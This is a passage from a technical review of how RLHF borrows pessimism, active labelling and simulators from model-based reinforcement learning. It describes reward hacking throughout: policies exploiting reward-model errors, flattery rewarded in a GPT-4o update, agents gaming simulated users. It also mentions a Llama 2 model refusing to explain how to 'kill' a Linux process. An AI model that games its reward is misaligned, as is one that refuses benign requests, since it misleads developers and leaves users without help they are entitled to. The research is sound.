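The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising the learned reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence maximises a lower bound on the true reward. The bound requires no error estimate for individual responses, only a small average error on the kind of responses the annotators compared.

KL offers no such protection, because a logarithm grows slowly. Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless response once in a million tries, and the reward model scores that response 10 and correctly scores everything else 0. Then ε is only 0.01, and the reward model looks excellent in testing. With a KL penalty and β at 0.5, the best policy gives the worthless response 99.8% of the time, because the penalty is only about 0.5 · log(1,000,000), or 6.9, which is less than the score of 10. With a penalty of half the chi-squared divergence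 and β at 1, so that the weight is still 0.5, the best policy gives it about 0.001% of the time.

This gives the same kind of guarantee as pessimism in offline control, where the data need to cover only one good policy well. Huang and colleagues also prove that DPO with a supervised loss lacks this guarantee unless the set of policies is convex, and for language models it is not.

χPO changes one line of DPO. It penalizes a mixture of the KL and chi-squared divergences, so the reward implied by a policy is β(z + log z) instead of β log z, where z is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. To make a response a thousand times more likely than under the reference policy, DPO needs a reward lead of 6.9β and χPO needs about 1,006β. The logarithm is necessary because under chi-squared alone the best policy can give some responses zero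 probability, and their rewards then cannot be recovered from the policy.

In tests by Xu and colleagues, χPO scored 39.2% on summaries and DPO scored 38.8%. On film reviews, χPO scored 92.8% and DPO scored 95.0%. χPO's better guarantee did not lead to clearly better policies in these tests, perhaps because the models and datasets were too small for the worst case to arise.

Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness as a KL penalty. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a problem in which the shortfall of best-of-n is at least a constant times √(N · ε²), up to a ceiling, where N is now the number of samples. In this problem, the reward model overrates one bad response, and drawing more samples makes that response more likely to appear and be selected. If ε is 0.01, the square root is 0.1 at 100 samples and reaches the ceiling at 10,000. The remedy is to apply the chi-squared limit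 to the selection, so that a response's chance of being selected rises in proportion to its score above a threshold and the top scorer is no longer certain to be selected.

All of this assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a single score. Real preferences can form a cycle, with annotators preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No response is then best, and the usual goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that data that covers one good policy is no longer enough for a guarantee. This makes sense, since showing that a policy is unbeaten requires some knowledge of the other policies. A version of χPO that trains against itself does have a guarantee, under a condition stronger than covering one policy but weaker than covering them all. Hahami and colleagues describe Gupta, Fisch and colleagues' *Mitigating Preference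 Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) as building pessimism into an objective based on preferences.

### Checking whether an update's direction is robust

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from how rewards affect training. GRPO gives each response a credit, called its advantage, and makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The worst errors are therefore those that flip the advantage's sign.

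They calculate how far the reward model's output weights would have to move to flip it. If h is the response's last-layer features and h̄ is the group's average, this distance is

Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is now the size of the change in weights to guard against and Δ is the smallest change that could bring the advantage to zero. Suppose two responses have an advantage of 0.6 each and features 1 and 4 units from the average. Their Δ values are then 0.6 and 0.15. With ε at 0.3, the first advantage falls to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.6, so training discourages the more unusual response.

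This differs from ordinary pessimism because the same rule raises the advantage of an unusual response with a low score. The rule also treats every direction in the weights as equally uncertain, including the weights for length and warmth in the earlier example, where 99 comparisons were about length and only one was about warmth. But it needs no ensemble and no access to the preference data, and it adds almost nothing to training time.

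Ono and colleagues used the gold-and-proxy design on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table gives the percentage of responses that beat a human-written one according to the gold model.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary GRPO variant | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
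| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO's gains were large where ordinary training went wrong and small elsewhere. They were also largest when the reward model was trained on few comparisons. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold model's scores, which a developer would not have. One of SignCert-PO's settings fixes the share of responses in each batch whose advantage changes sign, so the method flips that many signs even if the reward model is accurate. SignCert-PO also does not replace the KL penalty. When the penalty was very weak, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

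### Is robustness easier than estimation?

Supporters of these methods argue that robustness requires less from a developer than estimating uncertainty. An uncertainty estimate has to be right for whatever response the policy finds, and training pushes the policy toward responses where the estimate is wrong. An adversarial reward model only has to fit the comparisons, and a developer can measure that fit. A chi-squared penalty requires only the probabilities that two language models assign. Huang and colleagues think the difficulty of measuring reward uncertainty efficiently may be the greatest barrier to pessimism in language models.

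Anyone using these methods still has to choose how pessimistic to be, and the right choice depends on errors that nobody has measured. Penalties based on uncertainty share this weakness because they also need a weight.

A more serious objection, from Yu, Wu and Block (2026) in *From Curiosity to Caution*, is that a limit on the whole distribution of responses penalises all unfamiliar responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. In the one-in-a-million example, the chi-squared policy would avoid the rare response just as much if its score of 10 were correct. Ono and colleagues similarly show that, with a linear output layer, using one adversary for all responses adds the same correction to the update however reliable each response's reward is.

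Yu, Wu and Block instead subtract a separate penalty for each response. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and use its prediction error as the penalty. On school maths problems with 512 samples each, this raised the accuracy of best-of-n from 71.5% to 81.1%. But the network is trained without preference labels, so its error measures how unusual a response is, not how wrong its reward is. On a set of harder reasoning problems, picking the most typical response and ignoring the reward model got 22.1% right, while combining typicality with the reward got 11.0% and the reward model alone got 1.7%. When a reward model is that bad, almost any method that favours typical responses will look good.

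The objection seems right about chi-squared and COMBO, which subtracts the same 2β from everything outside the recordings. It has less force against RAMBO and PET. PET can lower a new response's score only as far as the comparisons allow. If the score comes from features that annotators have often rewarded, lowering it would mean mispredicting many of their choices, but a score that comes from a quirk of the network can fall a long way. The drop from a response's ordinary score to its pessimistic one is therefore a rough uncertainty estimate. Hahami and colleagues' derivation also connects the two approaches, since their adversary produces the variance penalty used with ensembles. In practice, an ensemble treats as plausible only the few reward functions its members learned, while PET searches among all those the network can represent.

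## The case for gathering new labels where the model is uncertain

Pessimism keeps a policy away from responses that the comparisons do not cover, but it cannot show whether those responses are good. Other researchers think RLHF should borrow a different practice from control and collect new data to find out. PETS and MBPO both ran the robot again with each improved policy and retrained the dynamics model on the results.

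### Acting, observing and refitting

When a robot exploits an error in its dynamics model, the failed attempt becomes training data that corrects the error. In RLHF, correcting an error in the reward model requires new labels.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, explains that old labels become less useful because annotators compared responses from the initial model, most of which deserved low rewards. The reward model is therefore poorly calibrated for the better responses that a trained policy writes. Developers can have annotators compare the new policy's responses, then retrain the reward model and the policy. The review calls this effective but expensive and slow.

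Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of each round of labelling and retraining. They used the gold and proxy design with small models: a policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 million and a gold model of 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. They then trained a new proxy on the labels and a policy against that proxy, with a very weak KL penalty.

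In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. The gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, partly because it gave the fourth proxy four times as much data as the first. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs also prevented the collapse, so fresh labels matter too.

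These results came from restarting the policy from its original weights in every round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the new policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its responses had lost so much variety that training with a better reward model could no longer correct the problem.

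### Optimism about what is unknown

Wolf and colleagues labelled every pair they generated. Active learning is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by selecting the most useful examples to label, and control researchers usually select them using some form of optimism.

Suppose a player can choose between the slot machine that paid out 60% of the time over 400 plays and a second machine that has paid out in two of four plays. If the player can keep playing, they have a reason to try the second machine, because it might pay out 80% of the time.

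An exploration bonus adds uncertainty to the estimate, whereas pessimism subtracts it. With a bonus of 1/√n, the first machine scores 0.65 and the second scores 1.0, so the player tries the second. If that machine keeps paying out half the time, its score drops below 0.65 after about 45 plays and the player goes back to the first.

Thompson sampling uses chance instead. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes it as drawing one plausible hypothesis from the agent's beliefs and acting as if it were true. Suppose the player starts by treating every payout rate as equally likely. After updating on the records, the player draws one possible rate for each machine and plays the machine with the higher draw. The second machine has the higher draw about 32% of the time. If it had 20 wins in 40 plays, this would fall to about 11%, and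 with 200 wins in 400 plays, to about 0.2%. With an ensemble, the equivalent is to pick one member at random and act as if its scores were correct.

Optimistic and pessimistic methods can use the same uncertainty estimate, with optimism adding it to the predicted reward and pessimism subtracting it. When an optimistic method overestimates an option, it tries that option and the result corrects the estimate. A pessimistic method may never try an option it underestimates, so the error can persist. In RLHF, trying a response can be as harmless as showing it to an annotator, so a developer can be optimistic about what to label and still be cautious about what to release.

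### Choosing comparisons with an ensemble

The oldest method in *RewardUQ*'s survey comes from Christiano and colleagues (2017), whose *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* helped establish modern RLHF. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. An ensemble of reward models predicted these choices, and people were asked to compare the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This rule helped on some tasks but did worse than picking pairs at random on others.

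Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues got much clearer gains with language models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). Their reward model is an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input called an index. Here the index selects one of ten small networks that each take the final features of a frozen language model as input. A term in the loss pulls each network towards its own random starting weights, so the ten stay different wherever the labels do not force them to agree.

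For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 responses and a rule picked two for a rater to compare. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested four rules:

- Passive exploration picks two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses that a single reward model scores highly.
- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most between the networks.
- Double Thompson sampling takes the favourite response of one randomly chosen network, then draws further networks until one has a different favourite.

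A case with two networks and four responses shows how infomax can waste labels.

| Response | Score from network 1 | Score from network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | −4 |
| D | −4 | 0 |

Infomax selects C and D for labeling because one network gives C a 98% chance of beating D and the other gives it 2%. But both networks rank C and D below A and B, so the label will not help find the best response. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, where the networks' predictions are 73% and 27%.

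The experiment supported this. Infomax did well early on but then fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which matched the performance of 30,000 passive queries with about a tenth as many labels. Double Thompson sampling also beat Boltzmann exploration, the best method that didn't use uncertainty estimates. On one prompt, the simulated raters slightly preferred the first of two responses, but both methods' reward models at some point rated the second higher. The uncertainty range of double Thompson sampling's ensemble still included the possibility that the first was better, and the ensemble later corrected its prediction, while the Boltzmann reward model was still wrong after 40,000 queries.

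A reward model built on a larger language model provided the labels. The language model that generated the responses never changed, so the experiment shows how quickly a reward model learns to choose among that model's responses, but not how well it resists a policy trained to exploit it. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) applied Thompson sampling while the policy was also training, and reported positive results.

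### Choosing prompts as well as responses

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used real human judgements. They hid the labels in a large set of comparisons between summaries and revealed only those their method requested.

The starting point was BALD, a standard measure of disagreement within an ensemble. It is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If every member gives a response a 50% chance of winning, the measure is zero. If half the members say 90% and the other half say 10%, the average is still 50%, but the measure is 0.37 nats.

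BALD alone did no better than random choice on summaries of Reddit posts, as Gleave and Irving had found in 2022. Melo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because annotators label in large batches and the comparisons with the highest model disagreement are often near-copies of each other. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term that favours prompts whose language-model features are far from those of prompts already chosen.

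BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit summaries. It needed 68% fewer when Melo and colleagues tested the same preference model on news summaries, which it had not trained on. The reduction on Reddit was about the same when the underlying language model had 70 or 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. However, Melo and colleagues measured how well the preference model predicted human choices and did not train a policy against it. The Reddit data also contain many comparisons for each prompt, which probably makes favoring new prompts unusually valuable.

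In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) choose prompts to label based on how much worse a wrong choice of response could be. For each response, they estimate a range for its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. For each prompt, they subtract the highest lower limit among its responses from the highest upper limit, and they collect a label for the prompt with the largest gap.

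Suppose one prompt has a response with a range of 0.85 to 0.90 and another with a range of 0.10 to 0.70. The second response is very uncertain, but it cannot score higher than the first, and the gap is only 0.05. If another prompt's responses have ranges of 0.50 to 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.80, the gap is 0.30. The method therefore selects that prompt for labeling and shows the rater the response that might reach 0.80.

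In the theoretical version, the algorithm explores optimistically, but its final policy is pessimistic and picks the response with the highest lower limit. Mehta and colleagues prove that this policy's worst shortfall on any prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T comparisons, provided the reward function is smooth enough. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee that adapts to the difficulty of the problem. The language-model version that Mehta and colleagues tested tended to beat random selection late in training, but they describe the results as somewhat noisy.

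### What the 2026 experiments found

The largest reported saving in labels comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a policy with 9 billion parameters and updated both it and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the current policy generated 16 responses, and they selected the pair whose predicted preference varied most across an ensemble of 100 small networks. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, this rule selected a pair with the answers "positive" and "Neutral" over a pair that said "positive" in two different ways.

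With fewer than 20,000 labels, Asghari and colleagues trained a policy that matched one trained by ordinary offline RLHF on 200,000. Some of this tenfold reduction in labels comes from using fresh responses, because they also did much better than offline RLHF when they updated continuously but chose pairs at random. Choosing pairs by uncertainty added another large improvement. They predict a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves far beyond the data, including to estimate how offline RLHF would perform with a billion labels.

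Their selection rule is essentially infomax, which had lost to double Thompson sampling two years earlier. A likely reason for the different result is that the policy was now improving too. If the policy had mostly stopped producing bad responses, infomax had fewer of them to select for labeling.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent gain from active selection. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses, a judge labels some pairs, and the policy trains on them directly. Their active rule chose the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. It took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection. Its clearest benefit was with one small model, where some runs using random selection collapsed and lost general ability but none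 using active selection did.

This is weak evidence against ensembles, because the rule doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty. But Oh and colleagues' explanation could apply more widely. They suggest that responses from the current policy are already informative, so a random sample of them works well.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules using responses from 30 language models, which a large language model judged. They used each set of labels both to fine-tune a model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the benchmark gain over the starting model for each use. Differences below 0.008 for fine-tuned models and 0.02 for reward models are within the noise.

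| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best against worst | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large model against small model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures. It tends to pair two strong responses, which is good for finding the best one but gives DPO little contrast to learn from. Picking the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality worked much better. With this rule or a similar one, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random pairs.

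Most of the fine-tuning gain seems to come from the gap in quality between the paired responses, not from the uncertainty estimate. Always pairing a large model's answer with a small model's required no labels and gave the best fine-tuned model, but it made a poor reward model. The ensemble was useful for selecting pairs that worked well for training both models, with two judged responses per prompt instead of 30.

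These experiments give stronger support for collecting new labels on the current policy's responses than for any particular rule about which ones to label. The best rule also depends on how the labels will be used. A comparison between two strong answers can improve a reward model, but it is a poor training example for DPO.

### Optimistic about rewards, pessimistic about dynamics

An agent can take both attitudes at once. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers an agent that has recorded trajectories but no rewards. It cannot act in the real environment, perhaps because the actions are medical treatments, but it can ask an expert which of two trajectories is better.

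The paper's method, Sim-OPRL, trains a dynamics model on the recordings and uses it to simulate new trajectories for the expert to compare. In simplified form, the policy that generates them maximises

estimated reward + bonus for reward uncertainty − penalty for dynamics uncertainty.

The signs differ because the expert's answers can correct the agent's reward model but not its dynamics model. If the agent overestimates a reward, the expert's answer will reveal the mistake. An error about what a treatment does will remain in the dynamics model, and the expert will waste time comparing impossible trajectories.

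The paper tested Sim-OPRL on robot benchmarks and a simulation of patients with sepsis. Sim-OPRL consistently achieved better returns and needed far fewer queries than a method that picked recorded trajectories by reward uncertainty alone. Like the infomax example, this result suggests asking about behaviour that a good policy might choose.

RLHF has no dynamics model, so only the reward terms from model-based reinforcement learning apply. Whether to reward or penalize uncertainty depends on the stage of training. A bonus for uncertainty is useful when annotators will see the responses before the next update, but the final policy is better suited to a penalty because nobody will correct it before release.

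### Stronger judges and automatic checkers

The new label can come from a language model instead of a person. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a reward model that takes little compute for comparisons where its uncertainty is low, and sends the rest to a stronger language model that acts as a judge. The policy update uses the judge's answers directly. The paper leaves retraining the reward model on these answers as an extension. Without that retraining, similar responses will need the judge again.

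Consulting the judge only where the reward model is uncertain makes the judge practical to use, but it depends on the model's uncertainty being high where its predictions are wrong. The judge never checks errors the model makes with confidence. A policy can also learn to exploit the judge's own errors.

Automatic checkers are the closest equivalent to a robot's sensors because they measure the outcome of each response as the policy produces it. Training with them doesn't require an estimate of reward uncertainty, although a test suite with gaps will still pass bad code. Checkers also free up human labels for open-ended tasks, but training on those tasks still has to deal with reward uncertainty.

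### What labels cost and what raters miss

The main objection to this approach is that human labels are expensive and may share the model's errors. The savings above partly address the cost, but most of them come from experiments with simulated raters, who reply instantly. Asghari and colleagues updated their models more than 300 times to use 20,000 labels. With real annotators, training would have to wait for labels at every update or use larger, less timely batches.

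Choosing which comparisons to label also takes computing time, which faster uncertainty estimates would reduce. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) update a running estimate of the reward model's uncertainty as answers arrive. They report that their method is faster and needs fewer labels than other Bayesian methods on control benchmarks. Even a slow selection rule may be worth running when the labels come from doctors or lawyers, whose time is expensive.

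Errors that every ensemble member shares are harder to fix. If annotators like flattery, every member learns to reward it. The members then agree about flattering answers, so the selection rule gives those answers no priority for labeling, and more labels from the same annotators would only reinforce the error. Fresh user feedback contributed to the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Simulations cannot detect this failure because they treat the simulated rater's preferences as the truth.

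Choosing comparisons where the model is uncertain can also make labels less reliable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the most informative comparisons can be hard for people to answer. Asghari and colleagues expect some comparisons to become too hard for people as AI systems improve.

Supporters reply that developers can also choose the raters and the form of the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a method that selects conversations and raters together, with the aim of narrowing the range of reward functions consistent with the data. A specialist can then judge medical answers, for example. Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI could explain why one response is better and a person could check the explanation.

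These measures help when some available rater can recognise the mistake. Fresh labels can then show that an unfamiliar response is good, which no penalty can do. If every rater would make the same mistake, more labels only make the reward model more confident in it.

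## The case that the analogy misleads

The case for using penalties, adversaries and active labelling with reward models depends on reward models being similar enough to dynamics models for the same lessons to apply. Sceptics doubt this and point to real differences, but some of those differences make RLHF the easier problem.

### Accurate models that produce bad policies

Engineers train a dynamics model to predict recorded transitions, but they use it to find actions that earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called this gap objective mismatch. They trained 1,000 dynamics models for the cart-pole task and 2,400 for the half-cheetah task, then compared each model's likelihood on test data with the reward a planner earned using it. Models with a higher likelihood on recordings of expert behaviour tended to lead to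 more reward, but likelihood on data spread over the whole range of states had no clear relationship with reward.

They also built a model that predicted well but controlled badly. They started with a cart-pole model whose planner earned a reward of 176, and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same except around one time step. Likelihood is an average over many transitions, so an error in the one that matters most barely changes it.

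Reward models have the same problem. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. It reports a correlation of 0.87 between 113 models' scores and their results when choosing the best of 16 responses. The scores were much less predictive of results from PPO training. Across 17 reward models, the trained policies were about equally good for any score from 49.8 to 68.5. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy when they came from a different starting model than the policy did. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three other studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily yield better language models.

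Lambert and Calandra think RLHF is worse off than control because its three parts, the reward model, the policy and the evaluation, are only loosely connected. Developers fit the reward model to one set of comparisons, train the policy to score higher under that model, and judge the result with benchmarks that neither stage used. Each stage can look successful while the chatbot gets worse. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because training had rewarded refusals that merely looked safe. DPO joins the reward model and the policy, but it doesn't change how developers choose comparisons or evaluate the result.

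This is a good argument against trusting held-out accuracy, but a weaker one against borrowing from control, because control also has objective mismatch and its uncertainty methods still work. In the cart-pole tests by Lambert and colleagues, networks without variance outputs never reached full performance, and those with variance outputs did better. Control researchers have also proposed direct remedies, which *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts into categories.

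Those direct remedies are harder to apply to reward models. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions near the best trajectory, which helped when data were scarce but required knowing that trajectory in advance. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) train a policy to seek out the simulator's errors, rewarding it by the size of the one-step error, and collect new data where it goes. This cut prediction error in the regions that matter for control by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. A developer could train a language model to seek out a reward model's errors in the same way, but would need people to identify the errors.

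### Nothing in the world contradicts a wrong reward

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows how obvious a dynamics error can be. The audit rebuilt a learned simulator of a four-legged robot from 10,000 recorded steps, none of which contained a fall. The rebuilt versions predicted held-out recordings accurately, and when policies trained in them, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. But in a physics simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

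An agent with a wrong dynamics model misjudges how to reach its goal, and its failure to reach the goal exposes the mistake. A wrong reward model misstates the goal, so only a person who knows what was wanted can recognize the error. For example, if a reward model overrates flattery, flattering responses score well under the training objective, and no failure reveals the problem. Lambert and Calandra conclude that many remedies for objective mismatch in control will not apply directly to learned reward models, because control has a true reward from the environment.

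Defenders of transfer can fairly reply that offline control, the setting of MOPO and MOReL, also lacks this correction while the policy is training. But before training, an engineer can check a dynamics model's uncertainty estimates on new recordings, as Singh did, and after training can try a few finished policies on the robot to set the penalty weight. Doing the same for a reward model requires asking people, and OpenAI's tests with users failed to stop the flattering GPT-4o update. The lack of an environment therefore makes pessimism harder to tune and check, but no less necessary.

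Control research has not solved the problem of misstated goals either. If a robot's reward formula leaves out wear on its joints, estimating uncertainty about the dynamics will not reveal the omission. Lambert and Calandra still recommend trying several techniques from control on reward models, including probabilistic loss functions, calibrated probabilities and ensembles.

### One response, one score

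In text generation, the transitions are known, so no one needs to learn a model of them. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the next state is that text with the token added. Each response is also a single step, a structure researchers sometimes call a bandit problem, as Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes.

Errors therefore cannot compound as they do in MBPO's worst-case bound. If every score is within 0.01 of the true reward, the policy's average score is also within 0.01 of its average true reward.

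Transitions in RLHF are deterministic, which makes the short rollouts used in model-based control unnecessary but does not rule out the other tools. The reward model can still be very wrong about a particular response, and the policy can find that response. Hahami and colleagues also treat the reward as the uncertain quantity in RLHF because the transitions are deterministic.

### When a perfect model makes things worse

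A result from control raises a harder question about what uncertainty penalties do there. If they work by protecting the policy from model errors, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned dynamics model with the true dynamics and keeping everything else the same. Since the true dynamics have no uncertainty, every dynamics penalty became zero.

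The table gives D4RL scores for MOBILE, which was at the time the best method with a dynamics penalty, and for RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Recorded data | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mediocre policy | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
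| Hopper, mediocre and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, mediocre policy | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mediocre and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With perfect dynamics, MOBILE collapsed on the hopper and walker datasets shown here, though the half-cheetah suffered much less. The cause lies in how these methods learn values. They use bootstrapping, which estimates the value of one step from the estimated value of the next:

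Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there.

Rollouts start from recorded states and stop after k steps. Sims and colleagues call a state "edge-of-reach" if a rollout can reach it at step k but no policy can reach it sooner. Such a state appears only as s′ at the end of a rollout, so training uses its value to update the values of other states but never updates it.

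Suppose that an edge-of-reach state has a true value of 0 but the network's initial estimate is 50. With γ at 0.99 and no reward along the way, the state one step earlier gets a value of 49.5, and the state before that gets about 49. Raising those values can also raise the estimate for the edge state, because the states are similar and no data correct it. The policy then moves toward the edge state, even though it gains nothing there.

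Two pieces of evidence support this explanation. On a walker dataset, the learned values grew so large that only rewards of about 100 million per step could account for them, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional task with the same failure, correcting the values of edge-of-reach states fixed it completely, although this changed the values of only 0.4% of the states used in training.

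RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate for the next state. The value functions disagree most at the edge, where they have had no training. Sims and colleagues argue that dynamics penalties had also been lowering the runaway values, but by accident, because dynamics uncertainty is usually high far from the recordings, which is also where the edge lies.

### What pessimism has left to do in one step

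This result undermines much of the evidence borrowed from model-based reinforcement learning for RLHF. D4RL scores partly reflect how well a method limits runaway value estimates, so a high score for one penalty is poor evidence that the same penalty suits a reward model. A stronger version of the objection is that pessimism mostly served to control errors caused by bootstrapping, and is unnecessary without it.

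That claim is too strong. If the equivalent RLHF experiment used the true reward in place of the reward model, a policy that raised its score would also raise the true reward, so overoptimisation could not happen. In a one-step problem, the score and the true reward can differ only because of reward errors, which a penalty on uncertain rewards is meant to address.

PPO complicates this slightly because it usually trains a value function over the tokens within a response. But the policy normally generates each response to the end, so no artificial cut-off leaves the value function untrained on some states. GRPO has no value function.

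Choosing the best of many options is enough to cause overestimation. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, used a language model and no value function to choose moves in the board game Diplomacy. The agent proposed several sets of orders, the model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the set with the best predicted outcome. When the model did not know the other players' orders, the predicted gain grew with the number of options but the real gain did not.

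Some of the evidence from control also still holds. PILCO failed when its planner ignored uncertainty, even though it does not bootstrap. Sims and colleagues also point out that dynamics models for the D4RL tasks are highly accurate, which leaves little model error for a penalty to correct. The audited robot simulators were much less accurate, and policies exploited them by going 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the original developers' policy did.

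### Language-model agents bring dynamics error back

The one-step argument applies to a chatbot that answers once. An agent that shops online or books a flight takes many steps, and each step changes what it sees next. Running real websites for millions of training steps is slow and expensive, so developers have begun to train agents in environments simulated by other language models. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) trains agents this way without access to the real test environment.

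DreamGym, the system in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), trains a language model to predict both the next state and the reward. The table compares success rates for an agent with 8 billion parameters after training with GRPO. WebShop is a simulated online shop, ALFWorld is a set of household tasks, and WebArena is a set of tasks on realistic websites.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
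|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Learned simulator only | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Learned simulator, then 5,000 real steps | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

This is similar to the tradeoff in model-based control, where simulated steps replace most of the real ones and a little real experience corrects the result.

Errors in a learned simulator can accumulate when it builds on its own predictions. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had agents choose actions inside a learned simulator and then replayed those actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, where the simulator predicted 99.9% of next states exactly, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions the agents chose in the real environment. In WebShop, where it predicted 79% of next states correctly, they succeeded 67% as often. Ni and colleagues found faster decay in Diplomacy. When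 a model did not know the other players' orders, its accuracy score for the fifth board was 86.5 if it saw the true board at each step and 55.4 if it had to build on its own predictions.

Methods from control are relevant again in this setting, including those that don't apply to a one-step problem. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trained a robot policy in a learned simulator with a MOPO-style penalty. A stronger penalty brought the imagined return closer to the return in a physics simulator but lowered the imagined reward. Developers of language-model agents could penalise uncertain steps in the same way. They can also check the simulator by taking the same action on the real website and measuring the next state, which isn't possible with a reward model.

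Simulated people are harder to check. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating agent tasks, uses a language model to play the customer. The paper reports that when this customer's replies varied little, the agent earned higher training rewards while its real ability declined, because it had learned phrasings that drew helpful replies. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real ones. The simulated users made tasks easier and gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas real people expressed dissatisfaction.

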